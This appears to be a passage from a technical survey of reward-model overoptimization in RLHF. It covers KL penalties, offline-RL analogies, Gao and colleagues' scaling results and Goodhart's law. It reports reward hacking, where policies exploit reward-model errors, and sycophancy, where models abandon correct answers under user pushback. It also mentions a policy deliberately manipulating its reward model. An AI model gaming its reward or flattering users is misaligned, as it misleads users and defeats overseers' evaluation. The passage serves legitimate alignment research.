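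| Behavior policy | The person or controller behind the log | The people or models that wrote the compared responses |
| Unknown | Rewards and next states for untried actions | How people would judge new responses |
| Estimated | Long-run values, and usually the behavior policy | The reward for a complete response |
| New attempts in training | None | As many as the computing budget allows, with scores from the reward model |

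### One score for the whole response

Offline Q-learning fits each estimate to another estimate, so errors add up from step to step. RLHF has no such chain, because the reward model scores the finished response. If g is the gold reward, training overestimates a policy by

E_π[r(x, y)] − E_π[g(x, y)] = E_π[r(x, y) − g(x, y)]

This is an average of single errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however long the responses are.

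PPO does train a value network, which predicts the final score from an unfinished response and learns partly from its own later predictions. Dai and colleagues warn that a reward model's mistakes lead to severe overestimation in this network. However, the network estimates the score the current policy will receive, without taking a maximum over untried tokens. Every sampled response also ends in an actual score from the reward model, which corrects the network's own mistakes. As a result, the reward model's errors persist without compounding.

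Selection bias also remains, because training still selects for the highest of many imperfect scores. Suppose the quality of the reference model's responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is then about 4.6 points above average, and half of that lead is error.

The chosen response is still 2.3 points better than average, and a larger n would improve it further. Under these assumptions, selection exaggerates the gain but never turns it into a loss. The gold reward falls only if the errors are larger or more one-sided among the responses that heavy optimization reaches. Human-feedback training doesn't use bootstrapping, the main reason value estimates explode in offline learning, but a reward model with a few very large errors can still ruin a policy.

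### New responses, old judgments

RLHF resembles ordinary online reinforcement learning in that the policy samples its own responses, but the policy receives only the reward model's prediction for each response, not the true reward. A developer who starts with 30,000 comparisons, as Dai and colleagues did, still has 30,000 after the policy has written a million responses. Collecting new labels in rounds would add to the data but would require more human work.

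Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, argued that RLHF in practice is much closer to offline than to online learning. *Efficient Two-Phase Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning from Preference Feedback* (Xu and Singh, 2024) cites this argument as a reason to study offline methods that learn from preferences.

RLHF most closely resembles offline methods that learn a model of the environment, such as MOPO (2020) and MOReL (2020). These methods use logged data to train a model of how the environment responds, then train a policy inside that model with some form of pessimism. A learned simulator of a robot can mispredict both the reward and the next state, and an error in the state carries into later steps. For a language model, the next state is the existing text plus one token, so only the reward has to be estimated.

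Exact transitions are an advantage for RLHF, but they also make it easy for the policy to find the reward model's mistakes, because it can try millions of responses and its simulator will always predict the next state correctly. MOPO handles model error by subtracting a penalty for its dynamics model's uncertainty, whereas the standard RLHF penalty doesn't depend on how uncertain the reward model is.

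### The same problem with simulated robots

Xu and Singh's experiments come close to RLHF but don't involve language. The learner has unlimited access to the simulator but no access to the true reward. Instead, it has 100,000 comparisons between pairs of 20-step movement clips, labeled by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true reward. The clips came from either an expert policy or a "medium" one, about halfway between expert and random. The learner trains a reward model on the comparisons, then trains a policy against that model.

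They compared four methods for the second step. One maximized the learned reward with no restraint. Another trained five reward models on separate parts of the data and subtracted a penalty where they disagreed. A third fitted a policy to the logged actions and penalized KL divergence from it. Their own method, action clipping, also fits a policy to the log, but lets the learner change each component of the fitted action by at most a fixed amount r.

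Action clipping is a limiting case of the KL penalty. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over all actions within r of the fitted action and gives zero to the rest, the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that gives probability to actions outside that range. The table shows averages over four simulated robots, calculated from Xu and Singh's results, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

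| Method | Medium data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that produced the data | 56.6 | 100 |
| Imitation of the logged actions | 58.6 | 92.9 |
| No restraint | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 25.8 | 17.2 |
| KL penalty | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| Action clipping | 78.2 | 102.9 |

Clipping did best on every dataset and was the only one of the four methods to beat imitation on average. Xu and Singh write that the other pessimistic methods generally improved on the unrestrained learner, but in their results the KL penalty did worse than the unrestrained learner on six of the eight datasets. They report only one penalty strength, 0.1, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. They also report the best policy from each run, which can hide a later decline.

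These results don't show that language models need clipping, because some of the failures were failures of search. On one expert dataset, the unrestrained learner never did better than a random policy in six million training steps. On two others, predicted and true performance did not rise and fall together, which does look like overoptimization. Xu and Singh note that clipping helps with search because the learner starts near a decent policy and has fewer actions to consider. A language model begins fine-tuning as a copy of its reference, so it gets much of that help whichever penalty is used.

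Their reward model also has a problem that most RLHF reward models avoid. It scores every step, but the labels compare only the totals of whole clips. Many different sets of step scores fit the same rankings, and a policy can exploit the wrong ones. A language reward model that scores only complete responses doesn't have to divide credit among tokens.

### Exact probabilities for the reference

Xu and Singh had to estimate the behavior policy from logged actions, as most offline methods do, but a language model's developer has the reference model and can compute its probabilities directly. The reference model and the model being trained both give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the developer can compute the exact KL divergence at each position, as sample code from Lambert does. The developer needs sampling only to average over texts.

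This avoids the exploding penalties that Rudner and colleagues found with fitted policies for robots. A reference model can also be overconfident, but the penalty on a token grows only logarithmically as its probability under the reference model falls.

Knowing the reference model's exact probabilities solves the offline problem only if the reference also produced the data. The argument is for staying close to the responses that the reward model learned from, and their distribution is usually unknown. Dai and colleagues therefore estimate it by keeping the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and training it on the compared responses while another part learns to score them. They call this estimate the behavior policy, and it requires the fitting step that an exact reference seemed to make unnecessary.

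Dai and colleagues had good reason to separate the starting policy's distribution from that of the reward model's training data. Their policy started from Alpaca-7B, while they trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models. They argue that the region within a given KL distance of the starting policy doesn't match the region covered by the reward model's training data.

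### Who wrote the compared responses?

Such mismatches are common in published preference data. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, sorts the common datasets by the source of their responses. Early work on DPO used pairs from two different people, as in Open Assistant, or from two different models, as in UltraFeedback and Argilla-OpenOrca, a design the paper calls "agnostic to the choice of the policy". *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trains a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same five public datasets, none of which can closely match both reference distributions.

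A direct preference method trains no separate reward model, but the same question arises because its implied reward also comes from recorded pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, describes one such set of pairs. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers built 200,000 pairs from two outside models. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. They chose this design because training their own model to further imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, while the contrast with a weaker model still gave a useful signal.

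*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the data for the ordinary chat version. Qwen3 32B and 0.6B again wrote 125,000 pairs. Another 125,000 came from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the remaining 10,000 were conversations of several turns. For Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, the developers mixed responses from the model in training with responses from other models, but Blank and colleagues could not find out which model wrote which response.

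When one model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one, we can say exactly what reward the data imply. Call their distributions p_C and p_R. Given two responses a and b, Bayes' rule says that a is the preferred one with probability

p_C(a) p_R(b) / [p_C(a) p_R(b) + p_C(b) p_R(a)] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward that best explains the labels measures how much more likely a response is to come from the larger model than from the smaller one. It does not involve the reference model.

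Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 different objections. Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. When they trained it only on the pairs written by the two Qwen models, the rate was 35%, and when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different models, the logarithm of the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote the pairs explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

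Supervised training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase, so the model was mostly learning the difference between the two writers. Including the reference model in the DPO loss did not prevent this.

When the reference model doesn't match the distribution of the compared responses, the KL penalty can also keep the policy where data are scarce. Suppose the reference writes in style A half the time and style B half the time, but 99% of the compared responses are in style B. A policy identical to the reference has zero KL divergence from it but a coverage coefficient C of about 25, which cuts the effective number of comparisons for evaluating it to about a twenty-fifth. A policy that always uses style B has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a C of 1.01. The penalty therefore favors the first policy, although the data cover it less well.

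A broad pool of writers reduces the problem. If the reference model wrote a share w of the compared responses, its coefficient C is at most 1/w, so C is at most 2 when the share is one half. This is one argument for on-policy data, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs written by the model in training or a recent copy of it. Since labeling during training is costly, developers often generate a batch of such pairs beforehand and mix it with existing data.

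*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a procedure in which the reference matches the data more closely. In each round of training, the current policy writes two answers to every prompt, a reward model called PairRM labels them, and the policy at the start of the round serves as the reference. The reference and behavior policy are therefore the same, at least at the start of each round, although the labels come from another proxy. Because the reference changes every round, the procedure does not limit the total distance from the original model.

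### Prompts outside the data

All of this assumes that the comparisons cover the prompt. The KL penalty compares two distributions over responses to the same prompt, and it is zero when the fine-tuned model matches the reference, whether or not the reward model was trained on similar prompts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar prompt may have no in-distribution response. Their method, which discourages unfamiliar tokens, would then have no safe response to steer towards.

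Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with unfamiliar states, but a robot can sometimes avoid them by choosing its actions carefully. A language model can't choose its prompts, so the simplest precaution is for the developer to train the policy on the kinds of prompts that the comparisons cover.

A fixed β is a weak safeguard here. Suppose the reward model's scores on an unfamiliar prompt are pure noise, normally distributed over the reference's responses with standard deviation s. The optimal policy then has a KL divergence from the reference of

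KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = s² / (2β²)

With s = 1, this is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 50 nats at β = 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing news. Training might stop well short of 50 nats, but no movement away from the reference would improve the answers. The model should stay at the reference on such a prompt, and the penalty keeps it close only if β is large compared with the noise.

A response can also become unfamiliar partway through. In the token-level description, the state includes the text so far, so one odd early token can lead to a state unlike any in the data, and the penalty may add little after that token. Dai and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate from there. This accumulation differs from bootstrapping because the response still receives a single final score, but the whole text moves away from the reward model's training data.

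The sycophancy results also involve unfamiliar prompts, which are two-turn conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of the chat version's preference examples had more than one turn, and a search for examples of users correcting a fact found 11. The model did not wrongly give in to the user in any of them. The training changed the model's behavior in a situation that was rare in the data, and the change depended on which models had written the other examples.

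### When is a response unseen?

Offline theory often relies on a sharp distinction between recorded and unrecorded actions. For example, Fujimoto and colleagues' proof that extrapolation error can vanish requires a policy that never takes an unrecorded action. If each action is a whole response, a model following that rule could only copy its data. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, that response has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, and no dataset is likely to contain it. Almost every good response is missing from the data, so a reward model always has to generalize, and what matters is how far it has to go beyond the data.

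Seen and unseen responses are easier to tell apart at the level of tokens. Dai and colleagues call a token supported if the behavior policy gives it a probability above zero, and a response supported if all its tokens are. In practice, the cutoff has to be a small threshold above zero, and what counts as unseen depends on that threshold.

The support rule and the KL penalty can also rank responses in opposite orders. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at probability 0.5, as above, and another has 99 near-certain tokens and one at probability 0.00001. For simplicity, assume the reference and the behavior policy assign the same probabilities. A policy that always gave the first response would have a KL divergence of 69 nats, against 11.5 for the second. With a per-token threshold of 0.0001, the support rule would accept the first response and reject the second. If reward errors come from single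 strange tokens, the support rule is more useful, because the KL penalty on the first response is large mostly because it is one of very many ordinary responses.

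## Does a stronger penalty reduce overoptimization or only stop it earlier?

A policy trained briefly with no KL penalty can end up at the same KL divergence from its reference as one trained for a long time with a strong penalty. If the penalty protects a policy from the reward model's errors, the penalized policy should have the higher gold reward. If the two do equally well, the penalty only determines the KL divergence at which training settles, and a developer could get the same result by stopping unpenalized training early. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison in 2022 and found that the penalty behaved like early stopping, though later experiments agree only in part.

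### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues worked in the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Their policies were GPT-3-style models fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations, and most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. For each comparison, the gold model scored two of the policy's responses to the same prompt, and Gao and colleagues always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This made the labels more consistent than people's would be. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the other 10,000. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance.

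To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model so that the initial policy scored 0 on average, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with unpenalized PPO, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from the initial policy.

In one of their best-of-n examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model is fallible too, and the experiment measures how optimizing one model's score affects another model's score.

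### Where gold reward peaks

With both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves using the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

For best-of-n, this distance depends only on n. If we rank all the reference model's responses to a prompt by proxy score, a randomly drawn response has a rank u uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

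The formula is exact if no two responses tie or repeat, and otherwise it is an upper limit. A looser limit is log n, because best-of-n can't produce any response more than n times as often as the reference does. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) also uses this limit.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. The table gives the formulas for both methods, with positive constants a and b fitted separately for each. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b − b·log d for reinforcement learning.

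| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

The best-of-n score peaks at distance a/(2b), which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

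In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If a larger proxy lowered b from a/2 to a/3, then by the formula the peak would move from 7.4 to 55 nats and its height would rise from about 1.4a to 2.5a. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons did.

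The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. When they plotted gold against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

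### What changing β did

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training with several values of β, keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, and the gold reward leveled off with it, at a point on the curve that the unpenalized run followed.

At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies did have higher proxy scores than the unpenalized one, but their gold scores were no better, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

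"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that its KL penalty result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and its experiments mostly used default PPO settings. In those experiments, PPO's own limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, for unknown reasons.

Lambert takes the opposite view in his book, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, although training may need more steps to reach that distance. The two claims can't both hold for the same setup, but they may hold for different ones.

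In an idealized case, there is a simple reason for Gao and colleagues' result. Suppose training has no penalty to the reference, but each update maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty, with coefficient c, to the current policy π_t. The formula for the best penalized policy, with π_t in place of π_ref, gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/c)

where ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Starting from the reference, t such updates give

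π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(t·r(y)/c)

The policy after t updates is exactly the optimum under a penalty to the reference with β = c/t. Stopping after 10 updates gives the same policy as training to convergence with β = c/10, so the gold reward must also be the same. Limiting each step would be another way of choosing β.

Real training doesn't take exact steps, because the policy is a network with shared weights and an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Gao and colleagues' penalized and unpenalized policies had different proxy scores at the same KL, so they can't have been identical. Any advantage of one training method over another at the same KL must come from this inexactness.

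### How far training falls short of the best possible trade-off

For a given reward and reference model, the reward–KL frontier is the highest average reward that any policy can reach at each KL divergence. The policies on it are the optimal penalized policies π* at different values of β. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) computed this frontier exactly in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*.

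Their starting point is an identity that takes two lines to derive. The formula for π* implies

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Averaging both sides over π*, then over π_ref, and subtracting the second average from the first gives

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

The best possible gain is therefore β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the toy example with one overrated response, at β = 2, the divergences are 0.28 and 0.11 nats. Twice their sum is 0.79, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 1.21 to 2.00. The identity applies only to the reward that the policy optimizes, and the gold reward fell by about 0.28 while the proxy reward rose.

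Monteiro Paes and colleagues find the frontier without training by drawing many responses from the reference model, scoring them, and reweighting them by exp(r/β). They used 10,000 samples per prompt, for summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and for safe responses with a 7-billion-parameter one. They compared the frontier with best-of-n, PPO, and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Best-of-n came close to the frontier at every n. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it at every KL divergence, even though the paper shows each method's best run from an extensive search over settings.

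When the reference model's scores follow a standard normal distribution, the frontier is √(2·KL) and best-of-n comes close to it. The best of 1,000 responses averages 3.24 at 5.9 nats, which is 94% of the frontier's 3.44. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the two methods' distributions become the same, per token, as responses grow long. Their proof assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for neighboring pieces of text, whereas a reward model scores the whole response. The number of samples must also grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats a token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples.

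The gap between PPO and the frontier suggests that better algorithms could get the same reward with less drift, but this may not be easy to achieve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a method that learns a value for each token. As β varied, the two methods traced nearly the same curve of reward-model score against KL on two datasets.

The plots by Monteiro Paes and colleagues show only the reward that the policies optimized, not a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' penalized runs moved closer to the frontier for the proxy reward, but their gold reward didn't improve. The method also can't estimate the frontier under heavy optimization, because reweighting 10,000 samples can give a KL divergence of at most log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A response that occurs once in a million draws will probably not be in the sample. If the reward model badly overrates such a response, the estimated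 frontier will miss it, but the policy may still learn to produce it with long training.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related objection to KL limits in general. Under such a limit, the policy still maximizes a flawed proxy, only within a smaller region, so correcting the reward is a more direct remedy.

### Staying near the recent policy

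Two papers from 2026 test whether a penalty to the recent policy works better than a penalty to the original reference. A penalty to the recent policy should only amount to a weaker penalty to the reference, according to the idealized argument above.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets, in which training uses an ordinary KL penalty but the current policy becomes the new reference after a fixed number of steps. They also derive that, with exact optimization, i rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/i.

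Their experiments trained small models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, resets gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence than every value of β they tried without resets. Policies trained with resets beat the reference summaries in 78% of comparisons, compared with 62% for policies trained with a fixed, tuned penalty. Resets also clearly helped on two of three other models. On the third, the largest Qwen model, the win rates were nearly equal, at 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

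Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens late in each round. Just after a reset, the gradients are large and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, both the gradients and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses shrink. They argue that continued training moves the policy to a flatter region, where small changes to a response have little effect on its score, and that reward models are more accurate there. Their proof assumes continuous actions rather than words, so the evidence for language models comes from their experiment.

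They also compared the methods with early stopping for each, which bears on Gao and colleagues' finding. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and stopped each run according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that beat the reference answers.

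| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Penalty on large gradients, no KL penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The unpenalized runs did worse than the penalized ones at every model size, by 4 to 9 percentage points, even though both could stop at their best point. This suggests that the KL penalty does more than stop training earlier. Selection may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Ackermann and colleagues chose the best penalty strength from a grid for each model, while the unpenalized runs had no such setting to tune.

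A more interesting explanation is that the algorithms differed. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs used PPO, which limits each update. Ackermann and colleagues' used a variant of GRPO with a single update per batch and no such limit. The penalty may therefore add little to PPO and more to a method without a limit. Neither paper tests this directly.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the two anchors in one objective. Their penalty is

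β · [w · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − w) · KL(π ‖ π_t)]

where w is between 0 and 1. They show that this equals a single penalty to a blend of the two models, proportional to π_ref^w · π_t^(1−w). As the policy improves, the blend moves with it. He and colleagues argue that standard PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around the reference and a region around the current policy, and that this overlap shrinks as the two models separate.

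With exact updates, it is easy to find where this training comes to rest. The next policy is proportional to the blend times exp(r/β). If the policy has stopped changing, then π_t equals the next policy, and solving for it gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(wβ))

This is the ordinary penalized optimum with coefficient wβ. At w = 0.1, which He and colleagues test, the combined penalty leads to the same policy as a reference penalty one-tenth as strong. At w = 0, the policy never settles and keeps moving towards the highest-scoring response. In their experiment at w = 0, responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end-of-response marker.

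Adding the second penalty to PPO on a dataset of helpful dialogues raised its win rate over the starting model from 81% to 88%. He and colleagues' own algorithm, which replaces PPO with a weighted form of supervised training, averaged 92% over three tasks, compared with 85% for GRPO and 79% for PPO. These figures are for each method's best checkpoint, so all of them again had the benefit of early stopping. On summarization the new method beat GRPO by 98% to 83%, but on harmlessness both scored about 86%.

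The plots of reward against KL from He and colleagues are weaker evidence. They measure their own method's KL to the blend, which is closer to the current policy than the original reference is, but they measure the other methods' KL to the original reference. Part of their method's apparent advantage comes from this difference in measurement.

### Collecting new labels

Another way to go further from the reference is to collect new comparisons from the current policy, train a new reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of doing this in k rounds. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If the rounds cover equal distances, each one contributes the gain at d/k, and the total is

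R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

At any total distance d, using k rounds instead of one adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. Setting the slope to zero as before shows that the peak is k times as far away and k times as high as with a single round, so the formula predicts that ten rounds, each stopped at its best point, give ten times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds.

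Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a main proxy reward model of 70 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy was trained for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies moved far from the reference model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats.

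By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred with any of the data-reuse methods Wolf and colleagues tried, as long as each round restarted from the supervised model. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Training on only the newest comparisons, which kept the dataset the same size as in the first round, also prevented the collapse but gave a lower gold reward. The improvement therefore came partly from more data and partly from comparing responses written by an already optimized policy. The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

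The fading gains contradict the prediction of steady growth, but these runs restarted each round from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that continues from where the previous round left it. When Wolf and colleagues tried that, the policy overoptimized in both the first and second rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. By then, its responses were so uniform that further training had little variety to learn from. Starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and finishing weights worked better, but still not as well as restarting from the supervised model.

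This is not a fair test of the formula, because the formula's rounds are short and Wolf and colleagues' were long. It does show why the stopping point matters more when a run continues from the last policy. An overoptimized policy is a poor starting point even with a better reward model. Restarting from the supervised model discards both the damage from overoptimization and the progress.

### Choosing β in practice

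If the penalty acts as early stopping, β is just one way to set how far the model moves from the reference, and developers have little need for a separate training run at each value of β. One run with a small β covers the whole range of distances, and people can judge responses from a dozen saved checkpoints to find where quality peaks. The KL divergence at that peak is a better guide for the next run than β, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward.

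A KL target measured in one setup carries over to only some others. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same target would have worked for policies of both sizes, but a larger reward model, or one trained on more data, would have required measuring the target again. A target found with best-of-n would be far too small for PPO.

The reward model's score is a poor basis for choosing β. At the same KL, Gao and colleagues' penalized runs had higher reward model scores than unpenalized runs but were no better in quality, so a developer who compares settings by that score will overestimate the benefit of the penalty.

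Another approach, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits the proxy score instead of the distance from the reference. Dai and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline. They first trained PPO without a penalty and compared its proxy scores with a gold model's to find the proxy score beyond which more optimization does harm. They then trained a policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference, with a multiplier that adjusts itself during training. The exact solution is again π* for some β, so the method doesn't improve on the frontier, but it finds β automatically and needs gold scores only once. If Gao and colleagues' result holds, the method will tend to stop too soon, because a penalized policy reaches any given proxy score at a smaller KL than the unpenalized run did.

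Stopping before the peak loses less of the gain than overshooting it by the same factor. By the reinforcement learning formula, a policy at c times the peak distance d has c(1 − log c) times the peak gain. A policy that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, which is half its distance, keeps 85% of the gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's KL keeps 61%. When the location of the peak is uncertain, a β large enough to stop the policy somewhat short of it is therefore safer than one that lets the policy overshoot by the same factor in KL.

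A penalty also has a practical advantage over a stopping rule, because a run with a large enough β settles, while an unpenalized run keeps moving and has to be monitored. Ackermann and colleagues' results are another reason to compare at least one penalized run with an unpenalized one, each stopped at its best point, especially when the algorithm doesn't limit the size of each update. Neither the penalty nor the stopping point is likely to help as much as a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the peak rose only when the proxy reward model was larger or had been trained on more comparisons.

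## Is overoptimization caused by responses the reward model has not seen?

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward began to fall later when the reward model was better, so the reward model's errors must have caused the fall. Two competing accounts describe where those errors lie. On the extrapolation account, borrowed from offline reinforcement learning, the reward model misjudges out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike those in its training data, and optimization moves the policy towards them. On the selection account, the reward model also misjudges responses like those in its training data, and optimization selects the ones it overrates.

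Keeping the policy near the reward model's training data prevents overoptimization if the cause is extrapolation. If the cause is selection of responses that the reward model overrates, the policy can go wrong even within that data, and the developer needs a more accurate reward model.

### Goodhart's law in four versions

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the causes of this failure into four categories in 2018, and Gao and colleagues apply these categories to reward models.

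Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. High scores then go partly to good responses and partly to lucky ones. If the gold reward and the error are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score p is

E[gold | proxy = p] = E[gold] + (p − E[proxy]) · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

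With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, as in the earlier best-of-1,000 example.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes responses out of the range where proxy and gold moved together. In Gao and colleagues' example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers even beyond the lengths where this was true. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart would require a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model, and Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for that.

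Extremal Goodhart is the same as the extrapolation account, while regressional and causal Goodhart can both happen on responses like those the reward model has seen. Gao and colleagues believe that extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall in gold reward. The variance ratio in the noise formula is a positive constant, so this kind of noise can't make the gold reward fall as the proxy score rises. Since it did fall, they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart was involved.

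They also use the categories to interpret their formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d). The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the amount by which a falls short of that slope to noise. They attribute most of b to extremal Goodhart. Under the same formula, retraining the reward model in rounds reduces the damage from b but not the effect of noise. However, these are interpretations of average curves, which don't show whether the responses that lowered the true score were unfamiliar to the reward model.

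### Noise with rare large errors

Noise with a different distribution can make the gold reward rise and then fall without any extrapolation. Suppose the gold reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 1 as well, but for one response in 100 it has a standard deviation of 10. Both kinds of noise are independent of the gold reward. The table shows the expected gold reward at four proxy scores.

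| Proxy score | Ordinary errors only | One error in 100 is large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |

Quality and an error of ordinary size almost never add up to a score of 8, so nearly every response with that score has a large error and close to average quality. The gold reward peaks at a proxy score of a little over 4 and then falls almost to its starting value.

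However, errors that are independent of quality can't push the average gold reward below its starting level, whatever their distribution. With such errors, a better response is at least as likely to score highly as a worse one, so selecting for high scores never favors bad responses. If a policy ends up worse than its reference, the reward model must be overrating bad responses more than good ones.

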